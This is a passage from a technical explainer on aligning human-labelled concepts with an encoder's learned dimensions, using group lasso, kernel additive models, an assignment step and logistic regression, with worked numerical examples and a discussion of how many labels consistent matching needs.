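to minimise over $r\ge 0$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r=\lVert z^j\rVert-\lambda\sqrt{p}/2$. If this is negative, the best length is zero. The solution is therefore

$$\hat\beta^j=\left(1-\frac{\lambda\sqrt{p}}{2\lVert z^j\rVert}\right)_{+}z^j ,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that zero replaces a negative value. All the coefficients of a dimension shrink by the same proportion, and if $\lVert z^j\rVert$ is at most $\lambda\sqrt{p}/2$, they all become zero at once.

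With four features per dimension and $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold is 0.1. Suppose that for the concept "hue" the rotation dimension has $z^1=(0.03,-0.05,0.04,0.02)$, which is only noise. Its length is about 0.07, below the threshold, so all four coefficients become zero. The hue dimension has $z^3=(0.64,-0.47,0.10,0.02)$, with a length of about 0.80. Its coefficients all shrink by an eighth, to about $(0.56,-0.41,0.09,0.02)$, so the fitted curve keeps its shape.

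The plain lasso would treat the eight coefficients separately. If its penalty moved each of them towards zero by 0.04, one rotation feature would keep a coefficient of −0.01, while the last hue feature's coefficient would become zero. A stronger penalty would remove all the rotation features but distort the hue curve further. No penalty would remove every rotation feature and keep every hue feature, because the largest rotation coefficient is greater in magnitude than the smallest hue coefficient.

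The plain lasso's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of features. Rotating a set of whitened features leaves them whitened and does not change which curves they can express. But a curve with coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$ before the rotation might have coefficients $(1, 0)$ after it. The lasso would then penalise the same curve differently, because the absolute values sum to 1.4 before and 1 after. The group lasso penalises the Euclidean length, which is 1 in both cases.

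When features of different dimensions are correlated, applying the formula once no longer gives the answer, but a solver can apply it to one group at a time. The solver holds the other groups' coefficients fixed, subtracts their fitted curves from the labels and applies the formula to the remainder. It repeats this for each group in turn until the coefficients converge. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* attributes this procedure, *blockwise coordinate descent*, to Yuan and Lin.

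Suppose each dimension has a single feature, position $M_2$ and hue $M_3$ have a correlation of 0.5, and the hue label equals $0.8M_3$ without noise. The label then has a covariance of 0.4 with $M_2$ and 0.8 with $M_3$. With a threshold of 0.1 and both coefficients starting at zero, the first pass gives 0.30 for position and 0.55 for hue. The second pass gives about 0.03 and 0.69, and the third gives 0 and 0.70, where they stay. Position drops out even though its covariance with the label is four times the threshold, because the hue dimension accounts for nearly all of that covariance. In this noise-free example, position drops out at any correlation below 1.

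### From the table to a permutation

If the largest entry in each row is in a different column, choosing those entries gives a valid permutation with the largest possible total. Estimation errors can cause this choice to match two concepts to the same dimension. In the following invented table, $M_1$ carries rotation, $M_2$ horizontal position and $M_3$ hue, but most of the labelled red objects are on the left, so the regression for position puts too much weight on hue.

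| Concept | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Hue | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Choosing the largest entry in each row assigns $M_3$ to both position and hue and leaves $M_2$ unused. In a one-to-one assignment, matching $M_3$ to position leaves $M_2$ as the best option for hue, for a total of $0.55+0.70+0.20=1.45$. Matching $M_3$ to hue and $M_2$ to position gives $0.50+0.70+0.80=2.00$. The other four permutations have totals below 1, so the assignment step chooses the permutation with total 2.00, which is the correct one.

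Three dimensions have only six permutations, which are easy to check one by one, but 60 dimensions have about $8\times10^{81}$. Standard algorithms for this *linear assignment problem* find the best permutation without listing them all. Their running time grows with the cube of $d$, so twice as many dimensions take about eight times as long.

The assignment step can also introduce mismatches. If the entry for hue and $M_2$ were 0.78 instead of 0.20, hue's largest entry would still be the correct one. But assigning $M_3$ to position and $M_2$ to hue would raise the total from 2.00 to 2.03, so both concepts would get the wrong dimension. Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee avoids such cases by requiring errors small enough that every row's largest entry is in the right place, which means the assignment step changes nothing. The step is useful in practice when some rows are wrong, but the guarantee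 doesn't apply then.

The units of the labels matter for the same reason. If annotators record position in centimetres instead of metres, and $\lambda$ for that concept changes in proportion, the first row of the table becomes 5, 50 and 55. The correct assignment then totals 51.5 and the wrong one 55.9. The ranking of entries within each row is unchanged, but position now outweighs hue when $M_3$ is assigned. Scaling every concept's labels to unit variance before the regression avoids this.

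A one-to-one assignment also gives every concept a dimension, whether or not a suitable one exists. If the regression for "expensive" sets every group to zero, the concept still gets whichever dimension is left over. Checking the size of the chosen entries before naming the dimensions helps catch such cases. When there are more dimensions than concepts, the same algorithms can leave some dimensions unassigned.

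### Correlation tables

The assignment step works with any table of scores, so simpler measures can replace the group lasso. Fokkema and colleagues compare it with absolute Pearson and Spearman correlations. Pearson correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the values, so it measures how consistently one variable rises or falls as the other increases.

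With one feature per dimension and labels of unit variance, $z^j$ is the Pearson correlation between the concept and $M_j$. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the group lasso only shrinks these correlations. The group lasso differs from matching by Pearson correlation when the relation is curved or the dimensions are correlated. For example, if a concept is the cube of a normally distributed dimension, their Pearson correlation is only about 0.77, even though the dimension determines the concept. A different dimension could therefore have a higher correlation with the concept.

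Spearman correlation is a stronger alternative. In the basic setting, each concept always rises or always falls with its dimension, so without label noise their correlation is exactly 1 in absolute value, however curved the function is. The concept's correlation with any other dimension is smaller unless that dimension also rises or falls in step with the correct one. With enough clean labels, Spearman correlation and the assignment step therefore find the right permutation without features, whitening or a choice of $\lambda$. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that it performs well in some simple settings, presumably because the relations there are monotonic, but point out that it has no theoretical guarantee.

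The argument for Spearman correlation does not hold when a concept has no natural beginning or end. In the image data, hue and rotation are angles, and both 0 and $2\pi$ stand for red. Suppose that $M_3$ is also the hue angle, but measured from a different colour. As $M_3$ rises, the hue label rises, drops from $2\pi$ to 0 at one point and then rises again. If all hues are equally common and the two starting points are about 76 degrees apart, both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation are zero, even though $M_3$ determines hue exactly. Spline features can approximate the drop, so the group lasso can still detect the relation.

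Correlation tables also have no natural way to score a block of several dimensions. For example, an encoder might avoid the jump by storing rotation as the cosine and sine of the angle. If the angles are spread evenly from 0 to $2\pi$, the rotation label has a Pearson correlation of zero with the cosine and about −0.78 with the sine. Keeping only the more strongly correlated dimension would select the sine, which has the same value at 30 degrees as at 150. If we know which dimensions belong together, the group lasso can put their features in one group and give the block a single score. The penalty then depends on the total number of features in the block, so that larger blocks don't gain an advantage by fitting more noise.

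Each entry in a correlation table is also calculated without adjusting for the other dimensions. In the earlier example, where position and hue have a correlation of 0.5, the hue label also has a correlation of 0.5 with $M_2$, while the group lasso reduces that entry to zero. The assignment step can often still find the correct match despite such an entry, but the table wrongly suggests that $M_2$ encodes hue.

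### The DCI importance table

Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) metric in 2018 to measure how well a representation separates known factors. The metric fits one model per factor to predict that factor from all the learned dimensions, and records how important each dimension is to each prediction. With a lasso, importance is the absolute value of the dimension's coefficient. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees that split the data at thresholds, importance is the reduction in prediction error from splits on that dimension.

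The disentanglement score of a dimension is 1 if the dimension is important for only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the dimension's importances after they are divided by their sum, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. If the table of group norms above contained importances, $M_3$ would have proportions of about 0.41, 0 and 0.59 and a score of about 0.38. Completeness is the same calculation applied to each factor's row, and informativeness is the prediction error.

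These scores summarise an encoder's quality and do not show which concept each dimension matches, but the table behind them can be used directly in the assignment step. Like the group lasso, the lasso version accounts for correlations between dimensions. But with one coefficient per dimension it can only fit straight lines, so it misses the shifted hue angle, as Pearson correlation does. Scoring a block would mean combining separate coefficients, and their sum depends on how the encoder rotated the block.

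Random forests can fit curves and jumps without a feature map, which makes them attractive when labels are plentiful, but their importances are less reliable when dimensions are correlated. A forest usually chooses each split from a random subset of the dimensions so that its trees differ. If hue and position are correlated and hue is not in the subset, a tree splits on position instead, and position gains importance that belongs to hue. Common software also scales the importances for each concept to add up to one, so even a concept unrelated to every learned dimension, such as "expensive", gets a full row of importances. The group lasso can return a row of zeros for such a concept.

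## Curved relations and yes-or-no concepts

The group lasso regression works well when a short list of features can express the relation between a learned dimension and its concept. Otherwise, some error remains no matter how many labels one collects. In the earlier example of a concept that is the cube of its dimension, a straight line leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Adding the cube to the list solves this, but one must already know the shape of the curve, and with a longer list the regression fits more noise. Fokkema and colleagues therefore propose another estimator, which allows an unlimited list of features and penalises complicated curves, but has a weaker guarantee. Yes-or-no labels instead require changing the error that the regression minimises.

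### Kernels and the curves they allow

A *kernel* is a function $\kappa(m,m')$ that measures how similar two values of a learned dimension are. The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-|m-m'|}$, equals 1 when the values coincide, about 0.37 when they are 1 apart and 0.05 when they are 3 apart. With $m_1$ fixed, $\kappa(m_1,m)$ is a peak centred on $m_1$. Adding up such peaks with positive and negative weights gives a curve, whose squared norm is a double sum over the same weights:

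$$\beta(m)=\sum_{\ell} c_\ell\,\kappa(m_\ell,m),\qquad \lVert\beta\rVert^2=\sum_{\ell,k}c_\ell c_k\,\kappa(m_\ell,m_k).$$

A kernel is *positive definite* if the double sum is never negative. Its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) contains all these curves and their limits. The space is called "reproducing" because its inner product of $\beta$ with the peak centred on $m$ is $\beta(m)$.

The norm measures height and roughness together. Suppose a curve has to equal 1 at one point and −1 at another. With the Laplacian kernel, the smallest possible norm is about 1.5 if the points are 3 apart and 4.6 if they are 0.1 apart. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-(m-m')^2}$, penalises sudden changes more heavily, with norms of about 1.4 and 14 for the same two distances.

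Every kernel corresponds to a list of features. The polynomial kernel $(1+mm')^3$ expands to $1+3mm'+3m^2m'^2+m^3m'^3$, which is the inner product of the lists $(1,\sqrt3m,\sqrt3m^2,m^3)$ and $(1,\sqrt3m',\sqrt3m'^2,m'^3)$. The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels correspond to infinite lists, but these don't have to be written out because the calculations use only $\kappa$. The second version of the preprint lists these three kernels and also $\cos(mm')$, which is not positive definite because it equals −1 at $m=m'=\sqrt\pi$. The similar function $\cos(m-m')$ would be a valid kernel.

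The estimator assumes an *additive model*, in which each label is a sum of one function per dimension plus noise. It chooses the functions that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^n\Big(C^{(\ell)}-\sum_{j=1}^d\beta^j\big(M_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d\lVert\beta^j\rVert .$$

If the concept matches a single dimension, all but one of the true functions are zero. As in the group lasso, the penalty can remove a dimension's whole contribution at once. The norms of the fitted functions then go into the table for the assignment step.

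These entries are harder to compare than the group norms, which after whitening were the standard deviations of the fitted curves. An RKHS norm also rises with roughness, so a small, wiggly curve can score higher than a large, smooth one. The norm depends on the dimension's units too. Stretching $M_3$ tenfold would increase the distance between the example's two points from 0.1 to 1 and reduce the Laplacian norm from 4.6 to 1.8. Scaling every dimension to unit variance beforehand removes the effect of units but not of roughness.

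### Running it with a standard solver

The search covers infinitely many functions, but by the *representer theorem* the best function for each dimension is always a sum of $n$ peaks centred on the labelled values. Any candidate function can be split into a sum of these peaks and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every labelled value, so it adds to the norm without changing the fit. The best function therefore has no remainder.

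Fokkema and colleagues prove the theorem by a different route, which shows how the penalty selects dimensions. They square the sum of norms and use the identity

$$\Big(\sum_j\lVert\beta^j\rVert\Big)^2=\min_{\eta}\sum_j\frac{\lVert\beta^j\rVert^2}{\eta_j},$$

where the weights $\eta_j$ are non-negative and add up to one. For norms of 3 and 1, the minimum is $9/0.75+1/0.25=16$. With the weights fixed, the problem is an ordinary regression with the single kernel $\sum_j\eta_j\kappa_j$, and a dimension with weight zero drops out. Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, describes the same equivalence. *Multiple kernel learning* is the usual name for learning these weights from data.

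Let $K_j$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of similarities between the labelled values of $M_j$. The problem is now to find $d$ vectors $c^j$ of $n$ weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\Big\lVert C-\sum_jK_jc^j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{(c^j)^\top K_jc^j}.$$

Standard group lasso software requires Euclidean norms in the penalty. A *Cholesky decomposition*, $K_j=L_jL_j^\top$ with $L_j$ triangular, provides them. Setting $\gamma^j=L_j^\top c^j$ turns $K_jc^j$ into $L_j\gamma^j$ and the square root in the penalty into $\lVert\gamma^j\rVert$. The solver can then run with $L_j$ in place of the feature matrix $\Phi_j$. Bach's version has an unpenalised constant term, which is equivalent to centring the labels and the kernel matrices. The preprint's objective omits this term, so it is safer to centre both first.

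The number of coefficients grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labelled images and 60 dimensions, there are 60,000 coefficients, compared with 600 when each dimension has ten spline features. Computing the Cholesky decompositions takes time proportional to $n^3$. To reduce the computation, Fokkema and colleagues use a *Nyström approximation*, which estimates each kernel matrix from a random subset of its columns. In effect, only the labelled values in the subset get a peak. A subset of 50 would leave 3,000 coefficients. With a few dozen labels, the full calculation is fast enough.

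### When the match converges

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the estimator is *consistent*: as $n$ grows, the probability that the estimated permutation differs from the true one tends to zero. The penalty $\lambda_n$ has to change with the sample size so that

$$\lambda_n\to0\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt n\,\lambda_n\to\infty .$$

The penalty must go to zero as $n$ grows, or it would keep shrinking the correct function. It must also go to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which chance covariances between the label noise and the wrong dimensions decrease, to keep those dimensions out. For example, $\lambda_n=n^{-1/4}$ meets both requirements, while $\lambda_n=n^{-1/2}$ decreases too fast. For finite groups of features, Bach shows that with a penalty proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, the probability of selecting exactly the right groups tends to a positive limit that is generally below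 one.

The theorem has four conditions.

- **A.** The features behind each kernel vary between images and have finite fourth moments, and the function space satisfies a technical requirement called separability. Bounded kernels such as the Laplacian and Gaussian have finite moments automatically.
- **B.** The dimensions are not too dependent. In particular, non-constant functions of separate dimensions must not add up to a constant.
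- **C.** The label is a sum of functions from the chosen spaces, a constant, noise and possibly a remainder that is uncorrelated with every function of a single dimension in those spaces. The noise has mean zero at every setting of the dimensions, and its variance stays between two positive bounds.
- **D.** The true functions are somewhat smoother than membership of the space requires. This always holds for a finite list of features.

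Condition B excludes the earlier case where $M_1=(M_2+M_3)/\sqrt2$, even though assuming one dimension per concept was enough to identify the match there. Condition C is weaker than the assumption of Gaussian noise behind the linear estimator's finite-sample guarantee, because the noise can have any shape and its variance can differ between images. The remainder could even be a product such as $M_1M_2$, if the two dimensions are independent and have mean zero.

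Hue measured as an angle violates condition C because its label drops from $2\pi$ to 0 at one point, while every function in the Laplacian and Gaussian spaces is continuous. The estimator may still approximate the drop well enough to find $M_3$, but the theorem does not cover this case. Fitting the cosine and sine of the hue label separately would remove the jump.

The theorem's statement mentions only these four conditions, but its proof relies on a result of Bach's that needs a further inequality. With one feature per dimension and one correct dimension $k$, the inequality is

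$$|\rho_{jk}|\,\frac{s_j}{s_k}<1\quad\text{for every wrong dimension }j,$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features and $s_j$ and $s_k$ are their standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.6 and the wrong dimension has twice the spread, the left side is 1.2 and the inequality fails. A wrong dimension with a large spread needs only a small coefficient to imitate the concept, so the penalty on it is low. With unit variances, the inequality holds at any correlation below 1. For curves, it can fail when a smooth function of a wrong dimension imitates a rough function of the right one, again because the imitation has a lower penalty.

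Bach also proves a near converse. If the left side exceeds 1 for some wrong dimension, no choice of $\lambda_n$ recovers both the true functions and the exact set of non-zero ones. But matching only requires the correct function to have the largest norm in its row. With a fixed feature list, the estimates approach the true coefficients as $\lambda_n\to0$ even when the inequality fails, so a wrong dimension may keep a small non-zero entry without affecting the match. For kernels, Bach shows that a regression with a penalty on the squared norms converges to the true functions under conditions A to D alone. The inequality is therefore probably unnecessary for finding the permutation, though the published proof uses it.

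People who also want exact zeros can use Bach's *adaptive* method. It first runs the squared-norm regression, then applies the group penalty, weighting each dimension's penalty by the norm of its first estimate raised to a negative power. Wrong dimensions have first estimates near zero, so they receive heavy penalties. This method selects the right functions even when the inequality does not hold. Bach ran simulations with 200 samples and four groups of two features, where two of the groups were relevant. In one example that violated the inequality, the ordinary penalty did not select the right groups at any strength, while the adaptive penalty did.

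None of these results gives the number of labels needed. The consistency theorem would still hold with a 40% chance of a wrong match at 1,000 labels, as long as that chance falls to zero as the number of labels grows. Bach also keeps the number of groups fixed while the sample grows, so the theorem does not show how the label requirement depends on $d$. The guarantee for the linear estimator does hold at a finite sample size, but only for a fixed feature list.

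### What finite-sample theory could add

Finite-sample studies of sparse additive models mostly concern prediction error. *Sparsity in multiple kernel learning* (Koltchinskii and Yuan, 2012) analyses a penalty that combines each function's RKHS norm with its typical size over the sample. It proves *oracle inequalities*, which compare an estimator's error with what someone who knew the relevant functions in advance could achieve. The inequalities bound the *excess risk*, the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. The method adapts to an unknown input distribution and degree of sparsity.

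For one relevant function with $\alpha$ derivatives, results of this type usually give a squared error of the order of

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}+\frac{\log d}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from estimating the curve, and $(\log d)/n$ is the error from finding which dimension the curve depends on. With two derivatives, 100 labels and 60 dimensions, the terms are about 0.025 and 0.041 before multiplying by constants. Doubling the number of dimensions would add only 0.007.

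A low prediction error does not establish the match, because a correlated dimension can also predict well. Establishing it requires an additional assumption about the dependence between dimensions. Suppose that the variance of any sum of functions of separate dimensions is at least $\theta$ times the sum of their variances, and that the fitted sum has a mean squared distance of at most $r^2$ from the true function. Each fitted function is then within $r/\sqrt\theta$ of its true counterpart. If the correct function has a standard deviation above $2r/\sqrt\theta$, its fitted version has the largest standard deviation. For jointly normal dimensions with pairwise correlations of 0.5, $\theta$ is 0.5, so this condition holds when $r^2$ is less than an eighth of the correct function's variance.

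This argument could supply much of the missing theory, though for a modified estimator that ranks dimensions by the standard deviation of the fitted curve instead of the RKHS norm. Koltchinskii and Yuan's penalty also differs from the matching method's. The argument still needs explicit constants small enough to be useful, since a rate shows how the error falls with more labels but not how many labels to collect. For now, anyone who wants a finite-sample guarantee for the match has to choose a fixed feature list and assume that it fits the curve.

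### Logistic regression for yes-or-no labels

Annotators often find it easier to answer "is the object red?" than to estimate its hue. A regression with squared error can use such answers as zeros and ones, but its predictions may fall outside that range. The *logistic group lasso* models the probability of a yes instead:

$$P(C=1\mid M)=\frac1{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=b+\sum_{j=1}^d\varphi(M_j)^\top\beta^j .$$

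It minimises the average *log loss* plus the usual penalty $\lambda\sqrt p\sum_j\lVert\beta^j\rVert$. The log loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%.

Whole groups vanish for the same reason as before. Let $\hat P$ contain the fitted probabilities. The coefficients of dimension $j$ are all zero when

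$$\frac1n\big\lVert\Phi_j^\top(C-\hat P)\big\rVert\le\lambda\sqrt p ,$$

that is, when its features have little covariance with what the rest of the model leaves unexplained. The group norms go into the same table, and the assignment step does not change. To use kernels, one can again replace $\Phi_j$ with $L_j$ and drop the factor $\sqrt p$.

Flexible curves matter less for yes-or-no concepts than for continuous labels. If "red" means that hue is below some cut-off, and $M_3$ always rises or always falls as hue increases, then "red" also has a single cut-off on $M_3$. A logistic model with untransformed $M_3$ as its only feature can represent this cut-off, however curved the relation is. But "green" covers an interval on the colour circle with a boundary on each side, so the model needs a feature that can rise and then fall.

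The guarantee for the linear estimator does not carry over to logistic regression because it assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance for every label. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability $P$ has variance $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $P = 0.99$. This variance also determines how much each image contributes to the curvature of the log loss, and therefore how precisely the coefficients can be estimated. Whitening and limits on correlation control $\Phi^\top\Phi/n$, but the logistic problem depends on a version of this matrix that weights each image by $P(1-P)$, and those weights depend on the unknown coefficients.

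When a concept has a perfectly sharp boundary, there is no finite vector of true coefficients. For example, if every object on one side of a cut-off on $M_3$ is red and every other object is not, larger coefficients always fit better. The penalty keeps the estimate finite, and the estimate may still identify $M_3$, but a bound on its distance from the true coefficients is meaningless.

Theory for penalised logistic regression can provide finite-sample bounds when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the weighted features are not too dependent. These bounds typically loosen as the smallest value of $P(1-P)$ falls. If a bound on the coefficient error is inversely proportional to this value, widening the range of probabilities from 10–90% to 1–99% makes the bound about nine times larger. Because errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, restoring the original accuracy would take about 83 times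 as many labels. This is the worst case, and the actual loss of accuracy can be much smaller if few images have extreme probabilities.

Fokkema and colleagues create binary labels for their synthetic tests by thresholding a continuous score at its midpoint, then fit logistic regressions. Because the score includes Gaussian noise, the probability of a yes follows the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. Even a complete logistic theory would therefore describe these labels only approximately, but the two curves have similar shapes, so the mismatch probably matters little for finding the dimension.

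### How much information a yes or no carries

Yes-or-no labels on $n$ images can form at most $2^n$ patterns. Telling 60 candidate dimensions apart for one concept requires a different pattern for each, and therefore at least six images. Continuous labels have no such limit. If they are exact and the relation is a straight line, three images are enough for any number of continuously varying dimensions. Two images determine a line for each candidate, and the third almost certainly rules out every wrong candidate.

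Six is a minimum that real labels rarely reach. Suppose that the labels are free of errors, that the concept has one unknown cut-off and that the 59 wrong dimensions are unrelated to it. A wrong dimension fits perfectly if all the yes images happen to be at one end of its range. With $n$ images, $k$ of them labelled yes, the probability of this is

$$\frac{2}{\binom nk}.$$

With ten images and five yeses, each wrong dimension has about a 0.8% chance of fitting as well as the right one, so on average 0.47 of the 59 wrong dimensions do. With 20 images and ten yeses, the average falls to about 0.0006. But if only one of the 20 answers is yes, each wrong dimension has a 10% chance, and about six fit perfectly on average. When a concept is rare, labelling a balanced selection of images is therefore much more useful than labelling a random sample. Exact continuous labels rule out wrong dimensions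 even more effectively, because a wrong dimension would have to put all the images in the right order or its exact reverse. For ten images, the chance of this is about one in 1.8 million.

With noisy labels, the loss from thresholding is smaller but still depends on how evenly the labels split between yes and no. If the underlying score is normally distributed, a cut-off at its median multiplies its correlation with the right dimension by about 0.80, and a cut-off that only 5% of the images exceed multiplies it by about 0.47. The number of labels needed to detect a weak correlation grows with the inverse square of its size, so these cut-offs require about 1.6 and 4.5 times as many labels as the unthresholded score.

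Yes-or-no answers also leave most of the transformation undetermined. They can show where on $M_3$ objects stop being red, but not how to convert other values of $M_3$ into hue.

### Factors that are themselves discrete

"Red" divides hue, a continuous factor, into two parts, so an encoder only has to recover hue. Other concepts have no continuous factor behind them, such as object shape in the image data, which is one of seven categories, including a teapot, a cow and a dragon. Most encoders' recovery guarantees do not cover discrete factors that depend on each other, because the proofs rely on smooth changes in the factors, independence or both.

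Suppose that each image shows one object, which is either red or blue and stands either on the left or on the right. Red objects on the left make up 40% of the images, blue objects on the right make up another 40%, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Colour and side then have a correlation of 0.6. Now define a variable, "match", which is yes for a red object on the left or a blue one on the right. Match is yes for 80% of red objects and 80% of blue objects, so it is independent of colour. Colour and match together also determine the image as fully as colour and side do. An encoder that looks for independent factors could therefore return colour and match instead of colour and side.

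Labels for "left" would not fix this. The label correlates at 0.6 with the colour dimension and zero with the match dimension, so the regressions for "red" and "left" would both select colour. A one-to-one assignment would then pair "left" with the match dimension, which on its own carries no information about the object's side.

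## When a concept depends on several learned dimensions

In the basic setting, the alignment map uses one learned dimension per concept, but a regression can give weight to several. This can happen because the concept combines several factors, as "warm-looking" combines an object's hue with the colour of the light, or because the concept corresponds to a single factor that the encoder has spread over several dimensions.

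A single row of regression coefficients cannot show whether a concept combines several factors or the encoder has mixed them. Suppose the row for "warm-looking" has weights of 0.71 on both $M_1$ and $M_2$. This could happen because the concept weighs two cleanly encoded factors equally, or because it equals one factor that a rotated encoder has spread across both dimensions. Labels for simpler concepts, such as object hue and light colour, help distinguish these cases. If each of their rows has only one nonzero weight, "warm-looking" is probably composite. If their rows also have two, the encoder has probably mixed the factors.

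A more direct check is to reverse the regression and predict each learned dimension from the labelled factors. The hue label is enough to predict a clean hue dimension, but predicting one that mixes hue with another factor also requires that factor's label. This check works even when the factors are correlated, as long as they are not interchangeable, but it requires labels for both factors on the same images.

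### How much mixing the match survives

Suppose that hue $G_1$ and position $G_2$ are independent with unit variance, and that a fraction $\eta$ of each leaks into the other's dimension:

$$M_1=G_1+\eta G_2,\qquad M_2=G_2+\eta G_1 .$$

Solving for hue gives

$$G_1=\frac{M_1-\eta M_2}{1-\eta^2}.$$

The negative weight on $M_2$ subtracts the position that leaked into $M_1$. The two dimensions have correlation $2\eta/(1+\eta^2)$, and $M_1$ alone explains a fraction $1/(1+\eta^2)$ of the variance in hue.

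| Leak $\eta$ | Weights on $M_1$ and $M_2$ | Correlation of $M_1$ and $M_2$ | Hue variance that $M_1$ explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.00 and −0.03 | 0.06 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.01 and −0.10 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 1.10 and −0.33 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 and −0.67 | 0.80 | 80% |

At $\eta=0.3$ the match is still easy to find. The right dimension has the largest weight, and hue has a correlation of 0.96 with $M_1$ but only 0.29 with $M_2$, a difference that would usually show up in 20 clean labels. But the finite-sample guarantee of Fokkema and colleagues no longer applies. Its *correlation condition* requires features of different dimensions to be almost uncorrelated in the labelled sample. With one feature per dimension, the correlations must be below 1/14, or about 0.07, which in this example means a leak below about 0.036. Strictly, their model fails at any leak above zero, since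 it assumes that the weight on $M_2$ is exactly zero. They report that both of their estimators also work well when the representation is not fully disentangled. The example suggests that this is because the guarantee's conditions are sufficient for finding the match but far from necessary.

The dimension that best matches a concept may still be an imperfect measure of it. With $\eta=0.3$, a map that uses only $M_1$ leaves 8% of the variance in hue unexplained however many labels one collects, and its output also changes when the object moves. The sparsity penalty can hide this. If both dimensions have unit variance, the lasso removes $M_2$ once the threshold exceeds about 0.155. At a threshold of 0.2, the row for hue has weights of 0.76 on $M_1$ and 0 on $M_2$, so $M_1$ looks like a perfect match.

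The problem grows with the number of factors. Suppose there are ten, and each dimension contains its own factor plus 0.3 times each of the other nine. The regression for hue then gives its own dimension a weight of 1.31 and every other dimension −0.12. The row looks cleaner than in the two-factor case, but the hue dimension now explains only 55% of the variance in hue because the small contributions from the other nine factors add up.

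Learned dimensions can be mixed even when the correlation between them is low. If hue and position have a correlation of −0.55 in the collection, a leak of 0.3 cancels it and leaves $M_1$ and $M_2$ uncorrelated, so the sample satisfies the correlation condition even though both dimensions are mixed.

### What a clean encoder costs in unlabelled data

Labels are only part of the data that the two-stage method needs, because the first stage has to train the encoder. *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gave the first finite-sample analysis of this stage for methods that use interventions. The analysis assumes that the observations are an unknown linear function of the factors. It uses one dataset collected without interventions and one more for each factor, collected after an intervention changed how that factor responds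 to its causes. The factors cannot be recovered if any one of them lacks an intervention.

The method compares the *score* (the gradient of the log density) of each collection with that of the ordinary collection. In the space of the factors, an intervention on hue changes the score only in the coordinates for hue and its direct causes. Because the mixing is linear, the corresponding change in the score of the observations lies in a subspace with the same small number of dimensions. The method estimates this subspace and uses a direction from it to compute a learned dimension for hue.

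To get within an error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the method needs at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta\right)^4$$

samples in each collection, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as much data. The constants also depend on the number of factors. In simulations with three, five and ten factors, one of the quantities in the denominator shrank exponentially as factors were added.

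The method recovers each factor only up to mixing with its direct causes, and the error $\varepsilon$ does not include this mixing. If position influences hue, the hue dimension may contain any multiple of position, and more data of the same kind would not reduce this mixing. This is a one-sided version of the leak in the worked example.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) improves on both the number of collections and the rate, again for linear mixing. Each intervention holds several factors constant at once, and nobody has to know which ones. For any two factors, one collection must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Eight interventional collections are enough for 60 factors, because there are 70 ways to choose four collections out of eight, so each factor can be fixed in a different set of four. The observations from a collection do not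 vary along the directions of its fixed factors, so intersecting the subspaces of all the collections in which hue varies leaves only the direction of hue.

The method recovers the factors up to order and scale, without mixing them with their causes. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the error in the estimated mixing falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with the sample size $N$, compared with $N^{-1/4}$ for the earlier method. If $\eta$ fell at these rates, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.036 would take about 70 times as much data at the faster rate and nearly 5,000 times as much at the slower one. Both rates are upper bounds on the error for linear mixing, so they can't be used to calculate the sample size needed for an encoder trained on rendered images. They suggest, however, that an encoder clean enough to meet the correlation condition could need far more data than one that only gives the right match.

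### Regression with several active dimensions

If the encoder is clean and the concept really combines $s$ factors, the additive model needs only a small change:

$$C=\sum_{j\in S}\varphi(M_j)^\top\beta^j+\text{noise},$$

where $S$ is an unknown set of $s$ dimensions. The group lasso objective stays the same, but the one-to-one assignment no longer makes sense, since "warm-looking" needs two dimensions and shares one of them with "object hue". One can instead keep every dimension whose group norm exceeds a threshold. Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee covers a single dimension per concept, or a block whose members are known in advance, so it does not cover an unknown set.

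The number of possible sets shows how much harder the search becomes. With 32 dimensions there are 32 candidates for $s=1$, 4,960 for $s=3$ and 201,376 for $s=5$. Perfect yes-or-no labels would need at least 5, 13 and 18 images respectively to give every candidate a different pattern of answers. The minimum therefore grows roughly in proportion to $s$, and only logarithmically with the number of dimensions. The regression must also estimate $sp$ coefficients. When correlations are small, the total squared coefficient error in standard theory is of the order of

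$$\frac{\sigma^2 s\,(p+\log d)}{n}.$$

With 32 dimensions and four features each, $s(p+\log d)$ is about 7 for one active dimension and 22 for three. A dense regression has 128 coefficients for any $s$. Sparsity therefore still saves labels when a concept depends on three dimensions, but most of the saving is gone when it depends on 16.

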